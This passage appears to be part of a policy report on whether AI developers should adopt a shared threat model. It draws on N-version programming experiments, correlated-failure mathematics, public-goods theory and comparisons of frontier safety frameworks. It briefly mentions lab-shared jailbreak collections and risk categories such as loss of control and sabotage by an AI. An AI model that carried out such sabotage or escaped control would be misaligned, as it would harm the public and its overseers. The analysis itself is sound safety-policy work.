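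*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson gave 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor by checking 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for every program so that the tests would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared their 241 outputs per case with those of a reference program.

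Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 such cases, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* Three or more programs failed together on 704 cases, and eight failed together on two cases.

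The students' shared background doesn't seem to explain the common faults. In a preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities. Experience didn't prevent them either, since the most experienced real-time programmer's work shared several faults with other programs.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Many were mistakes that a competent person could easily repeat. For example, a programmer can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, which must be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot about 180. One program failed 231 times for this reason and another failed 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

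Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, later traced the coincident failures to two mechanisms. Sometimes programmers made equivalent logical errors. In other cases they made apparently different errors, in different parts of the solution, that caused failures on the same difficult inputs. Threat models could fail in the second way too. One developer might miss the telephone call in an imitated voice because its staff think only about text, and another because its staff stop their analysis once the clerk has answered the email. The two mistakes would look unrelated to a reader comparing the developers' reasoning, but both would leave the hospital exposed to the same call.

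Knight and Leveson found about ten times the expected number of coincident failures, and the problem their programs had to solve may partly explain the size of that excess. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, observes that the launch conditions ask whether any of many sets of radar points has some property. A program can be wrong about one set and still give the right answer because another set satisfies the condition. The same cases therefore hide or expose errors in different programs. Bishop estimates that this alone could raise coincident failures by one or two orders of magnitude, so the factor of ten should not be assumed to hold in other fields.

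### The critics and the reply

The experiment drew years of criticism from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They objected that the programmers were students who had worked casually, on a small problem, with too few acceptance tests. They argued that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults, and cited their own experiment with six flight-control programs, in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

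Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the critics had counted faults when they should have counted failures. Independence concerns whether programs fail on the same input, and two different faults can make them do so. The critics had published no test of independence. The critics' specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed the algorithms in detail, which left the six programs little room to differ. The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on an average of 0.07% of cases, against 27% in one of the UCLA experiments, though Knight and Leveson allowed that the UCLA experiment may have used deliberately difficult cases.

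The most telling answer was a replication by a group led by NASA, which included Kelly. The group tested 20 programs that teams had written by a method close to the one the critics favoured, and it also rejected independence. The programs processed readings from motion sensors, a task that, according to Bishop, left little room for errors to stay hidden as they could in the launch problem. So the failure of independence isn't peculiar to the launch problem, although the tenfold figure may be.

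The critics were partly right about process, since careful teams make fewer mistakes and therefore share fewer. In a later experiment with a stricter procedure and much heavier testing, no fault appeared in more than two of the 12 programs, and 11 of them had no known faults by the end.

Groups of three of Knight and Leveson's programs, deciding by majority, failed about 17 times less often on average than single programs did, and Knight and Leveson never claimed that redundancy was useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, warn that some groups of three were still considerably less reliable than some single programs.

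### When AI agents write the programs

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of the 27 student programmers. They combined five coding agents, 23 underlying models and three programming languages to produce 69 attempts, and 48 of these passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of those 48 programs, 27 never failed on the million random cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

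Most of the common failures came from one geometry error. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs computed the circle through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. When the points are almost in a line, the circle through them can be enormous, even though a small one would contain them. Switching to another supplier's agent gave little protection. In 87 of the 158 pairs of programs from different agents where both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same cases. Changing the programming language did not remove the problem either.

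Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures, not far above 131. Voting could not correct the geometry error when the programs shared it, and shared errors matter most for blind spots.

### Why separate teams fail together

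Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that teams can fail together even if they work in complete isolation. To apply their argument to threat models, let θ(x) be the proportion of all possible developers who would miss pathway x. Littlewood and colleagues call θ the difficulty.

1. Choose one pathway x and two developers at random. They work separately, so the chance that both miss x is θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)².
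2. Nobody knows in advance which pathway will turn out to matter, so take the average over all pathways. The chance that both developers miss a random pathway is the average of θ².
3. The average of a square always equals the square of the average plus the variance. If p is the average of θ, then

P(both miss) = p² + Var(θ)

If the misses were independent, the probability would be p² alone. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every pathway is equally easy to miss. So if some pathways are harder to think of than others, developers will miss the same pathway more often than they would if their misses were independent.

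Suppose five developers each miss a pathway with probability 0.2 on average. Of all pathways, 80% are easy, and each developer misses an easy one with probability 0.05. The other 20% are hard, and each developer misses a hard one with probability 0.8. This gives the average of 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.2. But once one developer has missed a pathway, the chance that it is hard rises from 20% to 80%, so the chance that a second developer also misses it rises from 0.2 to 0.65, even though the second developer is no less careful.

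The chance that all five miss it depends heavily on how they work:

| How the developers work | Calculation | Joint miss |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, with independent misses | 0.2⁵ | 0.00032 |
| Separately, with easy and hard pathways | 0.8 × 0.05⁵ + 0.2 × 0.8⁵ | 0.066 |
| From one shared threat model | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Someone who assumed independence would conclude that a shared threat model makes joint misses 625 times as common. Compared with separate work on pathways of unequal difficulty, it makes them about three times as common. That is still a real cost, but it is a cost that a regulator might accept in return for comparable results. (Separate work also raises the chance that at least one developer misses a pathway, which matters wherever a single unguarded model is enough to cause the harm.)

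The factor of three depends on the invented figures. If developers miss easy pathways with probability 0.15 and hard ones with probability 0.4, the average is again 0.2, but the probability that they all miss a pathway when working separately falls to about 0.002, and a shared model makes such a joint miss 95 times as common. If everyone misses the hard fifth of pathways and nobody misses the rest, a shared model makes joint misses no more common. Sharing a model can therefore make joint misses anywhere from 1 to 625 times as common, depending on how much the pathways differ in difficulty.

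The table also assumes that the shared model is no better than one developer's own. If experts from several companies wrote the shared model together and it missed only 6.6% of pathways, it would do as well as developers working separately in the main example, and it would do better if it missed fewer.

How the experts combine their views matters a great deal. Eckhardt and Lee found that where more than half of all teams get a case wrong, adding teams makes a majority vote more likely to be wrong. Five developers would miss 94% of the hard pathways if their common threat model included only those that at least three of them had thought of, but 33% if it included every pathway that any of them had thought of.

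The example also shows why a single β is a poor summary of human error. β would have to be 62% to reproduce the joint miss for two developers, but 33% for five. Additional developers still help with hard pathways, but much more slowly than they would if their errors were independent. Eckhardt and Lee got a similar result for software, using a spread of difficulty that they thought reasonable. A majority vote among five programs cut failures about a hundredfold, compared with more than a hundred-thousandfold if the programs had failed independently.

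### Methods chosen to differ

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all teams find the same cases hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption and let teams use deliberately different methods. Method A then has its own difficulty θA and method B has θB. The same derivation gives

P(both miss) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

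The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to miss the same pathways. If the pathways that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the two are less likely to both miss a pathway than if their failures were independent.

Suppose half of all payment frauds involve breaking into a computer and half involve deceiving a clerk. Security engineers miss 10% of the break-ins and 30% of the deceptions, while fraud investigators miss 30% of the break-ins and 10% of the deceptions, so each group misses 20% overall. Two teams of engineers both miss a randomly chosen fraud with probability 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.05. A team of engineers and a team of investigators both miss it with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. If the two teams' misses were independent, the probability would be 0.2² = 0.04 in either case.

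Different methods help only if they are good enough. A third group that misses 60% of break-ins and 20% of deceptions also differs from the engineers, but this group and the engineers together would miss 6% of pathways, which is worse than two teams of engineers. Littlewood and colleagues give the same warning about software, and doubt that anyone could currently justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. A safer, more modest claim is that if two methods are equally good on average but weak on different problems, mixing them beats using either one twice, even if the covariance stays positive. When a single success is enough and the methods are otherwise equal, it is best to divide developers evenly among them, so five developers with three methods should split 2–2–1 rather than 3–1–1.

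Separate companies do not necessarily use different methods. Ron and colleagues draw this lesson from their AI-written programs, many of which failed identically despite differences in agent, model and language. A rule that only told developers to work apart would leave differences in their methods to chance. Littlewood and Miller's result favours choosing the differences deliberately, for example by having one developer start from what attackers want and another from what the AI model can do.

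### Testing the analogy

A common threat model is closer to the specification that all 27 programmers received than to any one of their programs, because it defines the problem that evaluators try to solve with their tests. The discussion above treats it as one of the programs.

This makes the risk from sharing greater than the 1986 experiment suggests. Knight and Leveson used a specification that an earlier experiment had debugged, and they believed that none of the common faults came from it. Their coincident failures therefore occurred even with a sound specification. Bishop reviews experiments in which the specification was flawed. In one, on reactor shutdown, only 12 of 104 faults came from the specification, but these made up 10 of the 18 faults that remained after acceptance testing. Testing had removed most of the programmers' mistakes but few of the specification faults. Tests that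 evaluators derive from a threat model have the same weakness, since they cover only the pathways in that model.

Teams working from the same flawed document can make different mistakes. In another of Bishop's cases, teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote programs for a reactor protection system, and every fault found in later testing came from gaps and ambiguities in the requirements. The teams had filled the gaps differently, so five of the faults appeared in only one program each and two appeared in two programs. A loosely worded threat model might preserve some variety in the same way, but it would reduce the comparability that was the reason for adopting it.

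A shared document also gets more readers. Teams in the NASA experiment each sent the coordinators an average of 150 questions about the specification, and in experiments of this kind the coordinators send corrections to everyone. Developers could improve a common threat model in the same way, though they would probably notice vague or contradictory passages more readily than missing pathways, because a missing pathway leaves no text to ask about.

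How much a shared specification adds to common errors remains uncertain. Shape of Code reports no known published study of the question. Bishop does list a few experiments that used more than one specification, but he considers the value of multiple specifications in preventing common design faults uncertain.

The analogy is weakest where an attacker is involved. Knight and Leveson's test cases were random, but a fraudster looks for an unguarded route and can use it repeatedly. The joint miss of 0.066 is a proportion of pathways, and those pathways could account for a much larger proportion of the harm. The five developers in the example also share nothing except the difficulty of the problem. Real developers may hire from the same universities and read the same papers, which would raise the joint miss above 0.066 even without a common threat model.

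The harm pathways that threat models miss are also hard to count, because no one has a complete list to check the models against. Knight and Leveson could identify every failure because they had a reference program. Even for software, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need.

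Developers might try to estimate how many pathways they have missed from the overlap between their lists. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, by marking and releasing some animals and then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose there are 100 pathways, with the same easy and hard ones as in the main example. Two developers find 80 each, and 73 of these are on both lists. The usual formula gives a total of 80 × 80 ÷ 73, or about 88. Together the developers have found 87, so they would conclude that they had missed one pathway, when they had actually missed 13. The estimate is too low because the formula assumes that misses are independent, whereas both developers tend to miss the same hard pathways.

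## When differences between developers protect the public

The monoculture objection assumes that the public is safer if one developer sees a danger that the others missed. This is often true for N-version programs, because a correct majority overrules a faulty program, but nobody holds a vote among AI models. If developer A thinks of the telephone call in an imitated voice and trains its chatbot to refuse, the fraudster can turn to developer B's chatbot, which has had no such training. A's insight protects the hospital only if it reaches someone else who can act on it.

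### Weakest-link and best-shot hazards

In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished between weakest-link and best-shot rules for public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contributed. In his example, each citizen of a low-lying island called Anarchia decides how strong a dike to build on their own land. The sea comes in wherever the dike is weakest, so one careless citizen can flood everyone. Hirshleifer's 1985 correction to the paper, *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gives this weakest-link rule as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is citizen i's contribution and X is the whole island's protection. Under the best-shot rule, X is the maximum, so a single success is enough for everyone. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applies both rules to computer systems and compares the best-shot case to a city with several walls, of which only the highest matters. He also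 considers a total-effort case, in which the contributions add up.

A harm pathway can be a weakest-link or a best-shot hazard, depending on where the remedy lies. If the only defence against the imitated voice is for chatbots to refuse to help, the hazard is weakest-link, because every developer has to install that defence and one unprepared developer is enough for the harm. But if A warns hospitals and they start ringing suppliers back on a number they already hold, the fraud fails whichever chatbot the fraudster uses. The hazard is then best-shot, because one developer's discovery was enough and A's rivals need not do anything.

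The rule also affects how hard people try. In Varian's model of a weakest-link system, nobody gains from being more careful than the least careful participant, so whoever has the least to gain relative to their costs sets the level of care for everyone. In a best-shot system, one participant does all the work and the rest rely on it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments that strongly confirmed the prediction that people free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under best shot. This is a problem for the case for diversity, because searching for unfamiliar pathways on everyone's behalf is a best-shot activity, which developers have the most reason to leave to one another.

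### The five developers again

The example of five developers who each miss 5% of the easy pathways and 80% of the hard ones, with a fifth of all pathways being hard, gave a joint miss of 0.066. For a weakest-link hazard the figure that matters is the chance that at least one developer misses the pathway:

easy pathways: 1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.226
hard pathways: 1 − 0.2⁵ = 0.9997
all pathways: 0.8 × 0.226 + 0.2 × 0.9997 = 0.38

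If all five developers use a shared model that is only as good as one developer's own, either they all miss the pathway or none does, and the chance that they miss it is 0.20. Sharing therefore nearly halves the exposure to weakest-link hazards. If the developers instead work separately, pool their findings and all act on them, a pathway stays open only when all five have missed it, and the chance of that is 0.066.

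| What it takes for harm to occur | Separate work, nothing passed on | One shared model | Separate work, pooled and acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one developer misses the pathway | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.066 |
| Harm grows with the number who miss it (average share of developers) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.066 |
| Every developer misses it | 0.066 | 0.20 | 0.066 |

The middle row would apply if fraudsters used whichever chatbot they already had. Sharing would then leave the average harm unchanged, but either all five developers would be exposed or none would.

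Most of what sharing gains in the top row comes from easy pathways. They account for 0.18 of the 0.38 under separate work, because one of five developers will quite often forget something the others all know, but only 0.04 under the shared model. For hard pathways the figures are 0.20 and 0.16, so sharing barely helps. A common threat model of ordinary quality therefore helps against weakest-link hazards in the way a checklist does, but pooling is what reduces exposure to hard pathways.

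Independence helped in the previous calculations but is a drawback here. If the five developers' misses were fully independent, with the same average of 0.2, the probability that at least one would miss a pathway would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67. Adding developers also raises the chance that at least one misses. With twelve working separately on the easy and hard pathways, that chance rises to 0.57, while the chance that all twelve miss falls to 0.014. Varian likewise finds that when participants differ in their costs, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more of them join.

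### How reliably a finding has to travel

Real developers pass on some of their findings, so they fall somewhere between the first and last columns of the table. Let t be the probability that a finding reaches all the developers who missed the pathway, in time, and that they act on it. Under separate work, the chance that some developers miss a pathway while others find it is 0.381 − 0.066 = 0.315. These are the cases that a warning can repair, so

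chance that at least one developer stays exposed = 0.381 − 0.315t

This equals the shared model's 0.20 when t = 0.181 ÷ 0.315, or about 0.57. Separate work is therefore better than the shared model against weakest-link hazards only if more than about 57% of findings reach everyone.

The threshold is higher if warnings can reach some rivals and not others. If each developer that missed the pathway acts on the warning independently, each must act about 75% of the time, because the public is exposed if even one ignores it. The threshold also rises if pathways differ less in difficulty. It is 68% when developers miss 15% of easy pathways and 40% of hard ones.

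All this assumes that the shared threat model misses as much as a single developer would. The threshold changes a lot if the model misses more or less.

| Share of pathways that the shared model misses | How often findings must get through for separate work to be better |
|---|---|
| 30% | more than 26% |
| 25% | more than 42% |
| 20% | more than 57% |
| 15% | more than 73% |
| 10% | more than 89% |
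| 6.6% or less | never better |

Separate work is therefore better than a shared model that misses 20% of pathways only if developers communicate fairly well, and better than one that misses 10% only if they communicate almost perfectly. In the last row, the shared model contains everything that any of the five developers would have found. If the shared model misses more than 38% of pathways, separate work is better even if developers never communicate.

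Free riding would have to be severe to spoil the pooled figure. If developers who expected to hear from others searched less, and each missed 90% of hard pathways instead of 80%, the chance that all five missed a pathway would rise from 0.066 to about 0.12, still well below 0.20.

### A more accurate algorithm and worse decisions

A well-known result about hiring seems to contradict the claim that a better-made common threat model can outperform separate ones. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a group can make worse decisions when its members all adopt a more accurate method. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates using either its own staff, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or a shared algorithm that is more accurate. The firms then hire in random order,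 and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

When both firms use the algorithm, whichever hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. Had it asked its own staff, it would have got their first choice, unless that person had already gone. The theorem needs two conditions:

1. When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list is better, on average, than the second choice on the same list.
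2. The firm that hires second does better when the first firm's ranking was less accurate, since that leaves better people in the pool.

Under these conditions, however accurate the two firms' staff are, there is a somewhat more accurate algorithm that each firm would choose regardless of what the other did, even though they would hire better people on average if neither used it.

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's worked examples are small. In one with three candidates, the firms' total value falls by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. They also describe a standard model of ranking errors in which sharing a ranking has no effect, and a case with 15 candidates in which a firm does better by using the same ranking as its competitor. The effect can be much larger in big markets. Peng and Garg, in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*,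 show that when there are many firms, errors are independent and extreme errors are rare, firms that evaluate candidates separately hire almost exactly the best ones, while a shared evaluation gets no better however many firms use it.

Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos later proved, in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, that firms acting in their own interest together get at least half the total value of the best possible arrangement, for any number of firms and sources of advice. (Jon Kleinberg wrote the 2021 paper.) Their proof assumes that no candidate has negative value. It also assumes that a ranking is at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one, given the positions of all the other candidates. If the wrong order can be up to twice as likely as the right one, the guarantee drops from a half to a fifth. With no restriction on the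 rankings, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

How much of this applies to threat models depends mostly on the kind of hazard. The loss in hiring arises because once one firm hires a candidate, the other has to choose someone else. Two developers can guard against the same harm pathway, and against a weakest-link hazard both have to, so the hiring result gives no reason to prefer separate threat models there. The result applies better to best-shot hazards. If five developers each have time to investigate one unfamiliar pathway and will share what they find, most of the effort is wasted if they all investigate the same one, even if they chose it from the best available list.

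The reassuring bound doesn't fully apply to threat models either. It covers firms that are free to use another source of advice, and a regulator that required one threat model would remove that freedom. The assumption about ordering is also doubtful, because a list weighted towards crimes with a historical record may well rank a familiar minor danger above a new and serious one more often than not.

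Raghavan has since become less worried about monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that both hiring models assume independent errors, which they consider implausible for both people and algorithms. They also simulated a third arrangement, in which all the firms use one pooled ranking based on the average of their separate estimates. With 1,000 candidates, the pooled ranking produced the best hires, followed closely by separate rankings and then by an ordinary shared ranking. Pooling is also best or tied for best in the five-developer example, but the order of the other two is reversed for weakest-link hazards. Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether pooling is practical, since somebody has to pay for all the separate estimates and for combining them.

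They take more seriously the objection that a group using one method may explore too little. People who always pick what currently looks best never learn about the options they pass over. The same could happen with tests for dangerous capabilities. A developer that has never tested whether its model helps with telephone fraud has no result suggesting that it should. If the first version of a common threat model omits telephone fraud, no developer using only that threat model will produce such a result.

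### What stops findings from travelling

Whether developers can get t above 0.57 depends partly on how many steps have to succeed. The developer that finds a pathway has to disclose it, and its rivals have to understand the warning and change something in response. If these three steps are independent and equally likely to succeed, each has to work more than about 83% of the time.

Disclosure is hardest for the most dangerous pathways, because a precise account of how to cause harm is partly a set of instructions. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) describes a tension between sharing safety advances and limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities. A one-sentence warning is enough for the telephone fraud, but to build a test for a biological weapon pathway, a rival may need the details that whoever found it would most want to leave out.

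Competition is a second obstacle. The finder pays for the research and everybody benefits, so companies have a reason to do less of it and wait for others. Mengesha (2026) similarly argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that whoever prepares for failures bears the costs, while the benefits are spread over the whole industry. Rivals may also learn from a warning what the finder's unreleased model can do.

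Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of US antitrust action may deter companies from cooperating on safety even where the cooperation would be lawful. The legal risk seems greatest when companies move from sharing information to acting together. A company that decides on its own to pause work on a model runs little risk. But if several companies sign an agreement to pause whenever one company's model fails a test, Felstead thinks a court might treat it as a restriction of output, which courts ordinarily condemn without weighing the benefits. The agreement that would do most to guarantee that every company acts is therefore also among the riskiest to sign. A legal requirement to pause would remove this antitrust risk.

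Liability for harm could have the opposite effect. Varian shows that weakest-link systems do better under a negligence rule, where a court sets a standard of due care and only participants who fall short of it pay for failures. Making participants pay regardless of how careful they were is generally not enough. A common threat model could supply the standard of care. Developers would then have a strong reason to guard against every pathway on the list, including any that a rival had recently discovered and added, but no extra reason to look for others.

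Developers do share some findings. The Frontier Model Forum's six members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, listed them in testimony to a congressional subcommittee as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Its *Progress Update* reports that members have shared all three, including collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), and that this has helped them improve security. Felstead notes that very few details of the mechanism are public. Outsiders can't estimate t without knowing how many warnings led to a change at every member. For weakest-link hazards, developers outside the group matter just as much. If a seventh company sells a comparable model and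 never receives the warning, t is zero for the industry, however well the six members communicate.

The calculation also requires more than information sharing. In a May issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, and warns that mechanisms that confuse the three may suit none of these purposes. Mengesha proposes that organisations exchange their response plans in advance, including how they would get from a signal to a decision. A finder could then at least see whether a rival had any procedure for acting on a warning.

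In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's models. This avoids part of the problem, because a company that tests a rival's model itself doesn't have to explain its method well enough for the rival to reproduce it. Felstead considers the exercise limited because the companies tested models they had already released, so any warning came after the public had access.

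### Gaps that attackers know about

Attackers choose which harm pathway to use, whereas the calculations so far treat it as random. Opponents of common threat models argue that a gap known to exist at every developer will attract attacks. A published list makes such a gap easier to find, since a fraudster who has thought of the telephone call can check whether the list mentions it.

A common threat model helps an attacker less than it first appears to. In the five-developer example, each developer misses a random pathway with probability 0.2, whether they share a threat model or work separately. In both cases, an attacker who tries a new pathway each time on one chatbot will need five attempts on average to succeed. Someone who needs only one chatbot, like the hospital fraudster, has more pathways to choose from when developers work separately, because 38% of pathways then work on at least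 one of the five chatbots, compared with 20% under a common threat model.

Once an attacker has found an opening, it is more useful if developers share a threat model, because it then works against all of them. If developers build their threat models separately, the opening works against any given rival with probability 0.65, which is also the probability that a second developer misses a threat the first has missed. The difference matters if the attacker wants to hit many systems at once, or to move to another chatbot after the first company closes the attacker's accounts.

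Varian's short model of attack and defence suggests when an attack method that works against several developers would tip the balance. Each side has a ratio, the cost of a unit of effort divided by what it stands to gain. The attacker gives up if the defender's ratio is lower. If the attacker's is lower, the attack continues and the defender has to make its maximum effort. Suppose, with invented figures, that effort costs a developer 2 and success is worth 10, a ratio of 0.2. The attacker's effort costs 3 and success is worth 10, a ratio of 0.3, so there is no attack. If the same method works against five developers, the attacker stands to gain 50 and its ratio falls to 0.06. A developer that counts only its own losses still has a ratio of 0.2, so the attack goes ahead. But if one repair serves all five developers and they count their losses together, their ratio is 2 ÷ 50, or 0.04, and the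 attacker gives up again.

Keeping threat models secret would deny attackers the information in them, but it would also hide gaps from people who might point them out. Shostack + Friends' *Publish your threat model!* argues for publication and gives the example of Cursor, an AI coding tool. A security researcher reported a flaw in its macOS application, and the developers replied that the flaw was outside their threat model and they had no plans to fix it. Because the threat model was not public, nobody outside could tell whether the developers had excluded such flaws before the report or only in response to it. If it had been published, customers could have judged the exclusion, and a rival with a similar product could have checked whether it had made the same one.

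## How far AI developers' threat models already coincide

Standardising threat models destroys little variety if there was little to begin with. In the five-developer example, the chance that all five miss a pathway is 0.066 if they work separately and 0.20 if they share a threat model. Real developers may fall somewhere in between, because companies that never agreed on a standard can still take their ideas from the same places. Suppose that for a share w of pathways the five developers all rely on one source, so that they find the pathway together or miss it together. Then

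chance of a joint miss = 0.20w + 0.066(1 − w)

If w is zero, adopting a common threat model triples the chance of a joint miss. If w is 0.5, that chance is already 0.133, and adopting a common threat model raises it by half. If w is 0.9, the increase is only about 7%.

Developers publish the headings of their threat models, and these headings are easy to count. But outsiders can't measure w, because developers keep most of the reasoning under the headings private.

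### Which risks developers list

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of twelve companies. Eleven list biological or chemical weapons, and eleven list cyberattacks if Cohere's entry on malware counts. Six list AI that automates AI research. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA list manipulation or persuasion, only Cohere and NVIDIA list unlawful discrimination, and only Cohere lists child sexual exploitation.

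That comparison dates from December 2025, and several companies have since rewritten their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) sets out what nine companies had published by 3 June 2026. Four of them (DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral) had no framework of their own. The other five changed like this:

| Risk area | Companies listing it, late 2025 | Companies listing it, mid-2026 |
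|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | All five | All five |
| Cyberattacks | All five | All five |
| AI that automates AI research | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | The same three |
| Loss of control, including sabotage by an AI | Google DeepMind, xAI | All five |
| Harmful manipulation | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI |

A crude measure of overlap is to take each pair of companies and divide the number of areas that both list by the number that either lists. Identical lists score 1. The average over the ten pairs was 0.62 in late 2025 and 0.76 in mid-2026. (The xAI entry is probably out of date, since Zhang cites a framework from 31 December 2025 and the index uses one from August.)

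Developers' lists of risks are converging, but much of the new agreement comes from regulators. The EU's Code of Practice specifies four risks that every signatory must assess: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers all four, as does the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May to show how its practices fit new legal requirements. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic had left persuasion out of its commitments a year earlier because it thought the risk was too poorly understood.

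Anthropic and OpenAI also keep their own frameworks, which listed the same three areas in late 2025. By April 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had dropped cyberattacks and added high-stakes sabotage by an AI, while OpenAI's framework was unchanged, so the overlap fell from 1 to 0.5. The two companies' lists for regulators agree more than the lists they write for themselves.

### How much of the pathways is public

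AI developers' threat models for biology are similar in substance, whereas in other areas a shared heading can cover quite different models. The passages that METR collected from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Magic and G42 all describe roughly the same two scenarios. In one, somebody with limited training makes a weapon with AI's help. In the other, AI helps people, usually experts, develop a new and worse weapon. The companies differ over what counts as catastrophic. OpenAI's framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, whereas Anthropic's compliance framework starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion.

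Below the level of scenarios, there is little left to compare. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria for SaferAI, a non-profit. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A criterion that the company never mentions scores 0%, one that it partly addresses scores 25%, and one that it fulfils to the highest standard scores 100%. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider". Overall scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The criteria on identifying risks bear most on blind spots:

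| Criterion | Scores |
|---|---|
| Covers the known risks | OpenAI 63%, Google DeepMind 43%, others lower |
| Gives reasons for leaving risks out | Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 above 10% |
| Has a process for finding unknown kinds of risk | Nobody above 10% |
| Models how risks lead to harm | Meta 41%, xAI 31%, others 4–29% |

Meta publishes threat scenarios, such as an AI that breaks into a well-protected corporate network without human help. xAI publishes a list of five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon and restricts its models' help with them. Stelling and colleagues treat xAI's steps as the best current practice, which suggests that the current standard is low.

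If a developer leaves out a risk without saying why, readers can't tell a deliberate exclusion from a blind spot. Cohere did better here than its overall score suggests, because it openly rejected autonomy and self-replication, saying that studies of them lack clear threat models and mature methods.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice of any peer on every criterion. It would score 54% overall, three times the median, and 47% on identifying risks, where the best single company scores 32%. If all twelve companies had copied one document, these combined scores would be no higher than the best company's, so their frameworks still contain a fair amount of useful variety. But companies can't borrow much from each other on unknown risks, where none scores above 10%.

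All these figures measure written commitments. A company may search for new risks without having promised to, or may fail to do so despite a promise. One researcher first scored each criterion and others reviewed the scores, so another team might well get different numbers.

The closest thing to an update is the safety frameworks section of the Future of Life Institute's index, which follows SaferAI's structure but uses a different panel and letter grades. It gives Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The frameworks' treatment of unknown risks had barely changed by June 2026. Meta promised threat-modelling exercises for models with new capabilities, including workshops where experts look for new catastrophic outcomes. Google DeepMind promised to keep assessing whether there were other risk areas. Neither Anthropic framework specified a way of finding new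 kinds of risk before release, though the company does consult experts and investigate incidents. Anthropic must now discuss its threat models in a risk report every three to six months, so it may publish more of its pathways there than in the framework itself.

### Why threat models resemble each other without a standard

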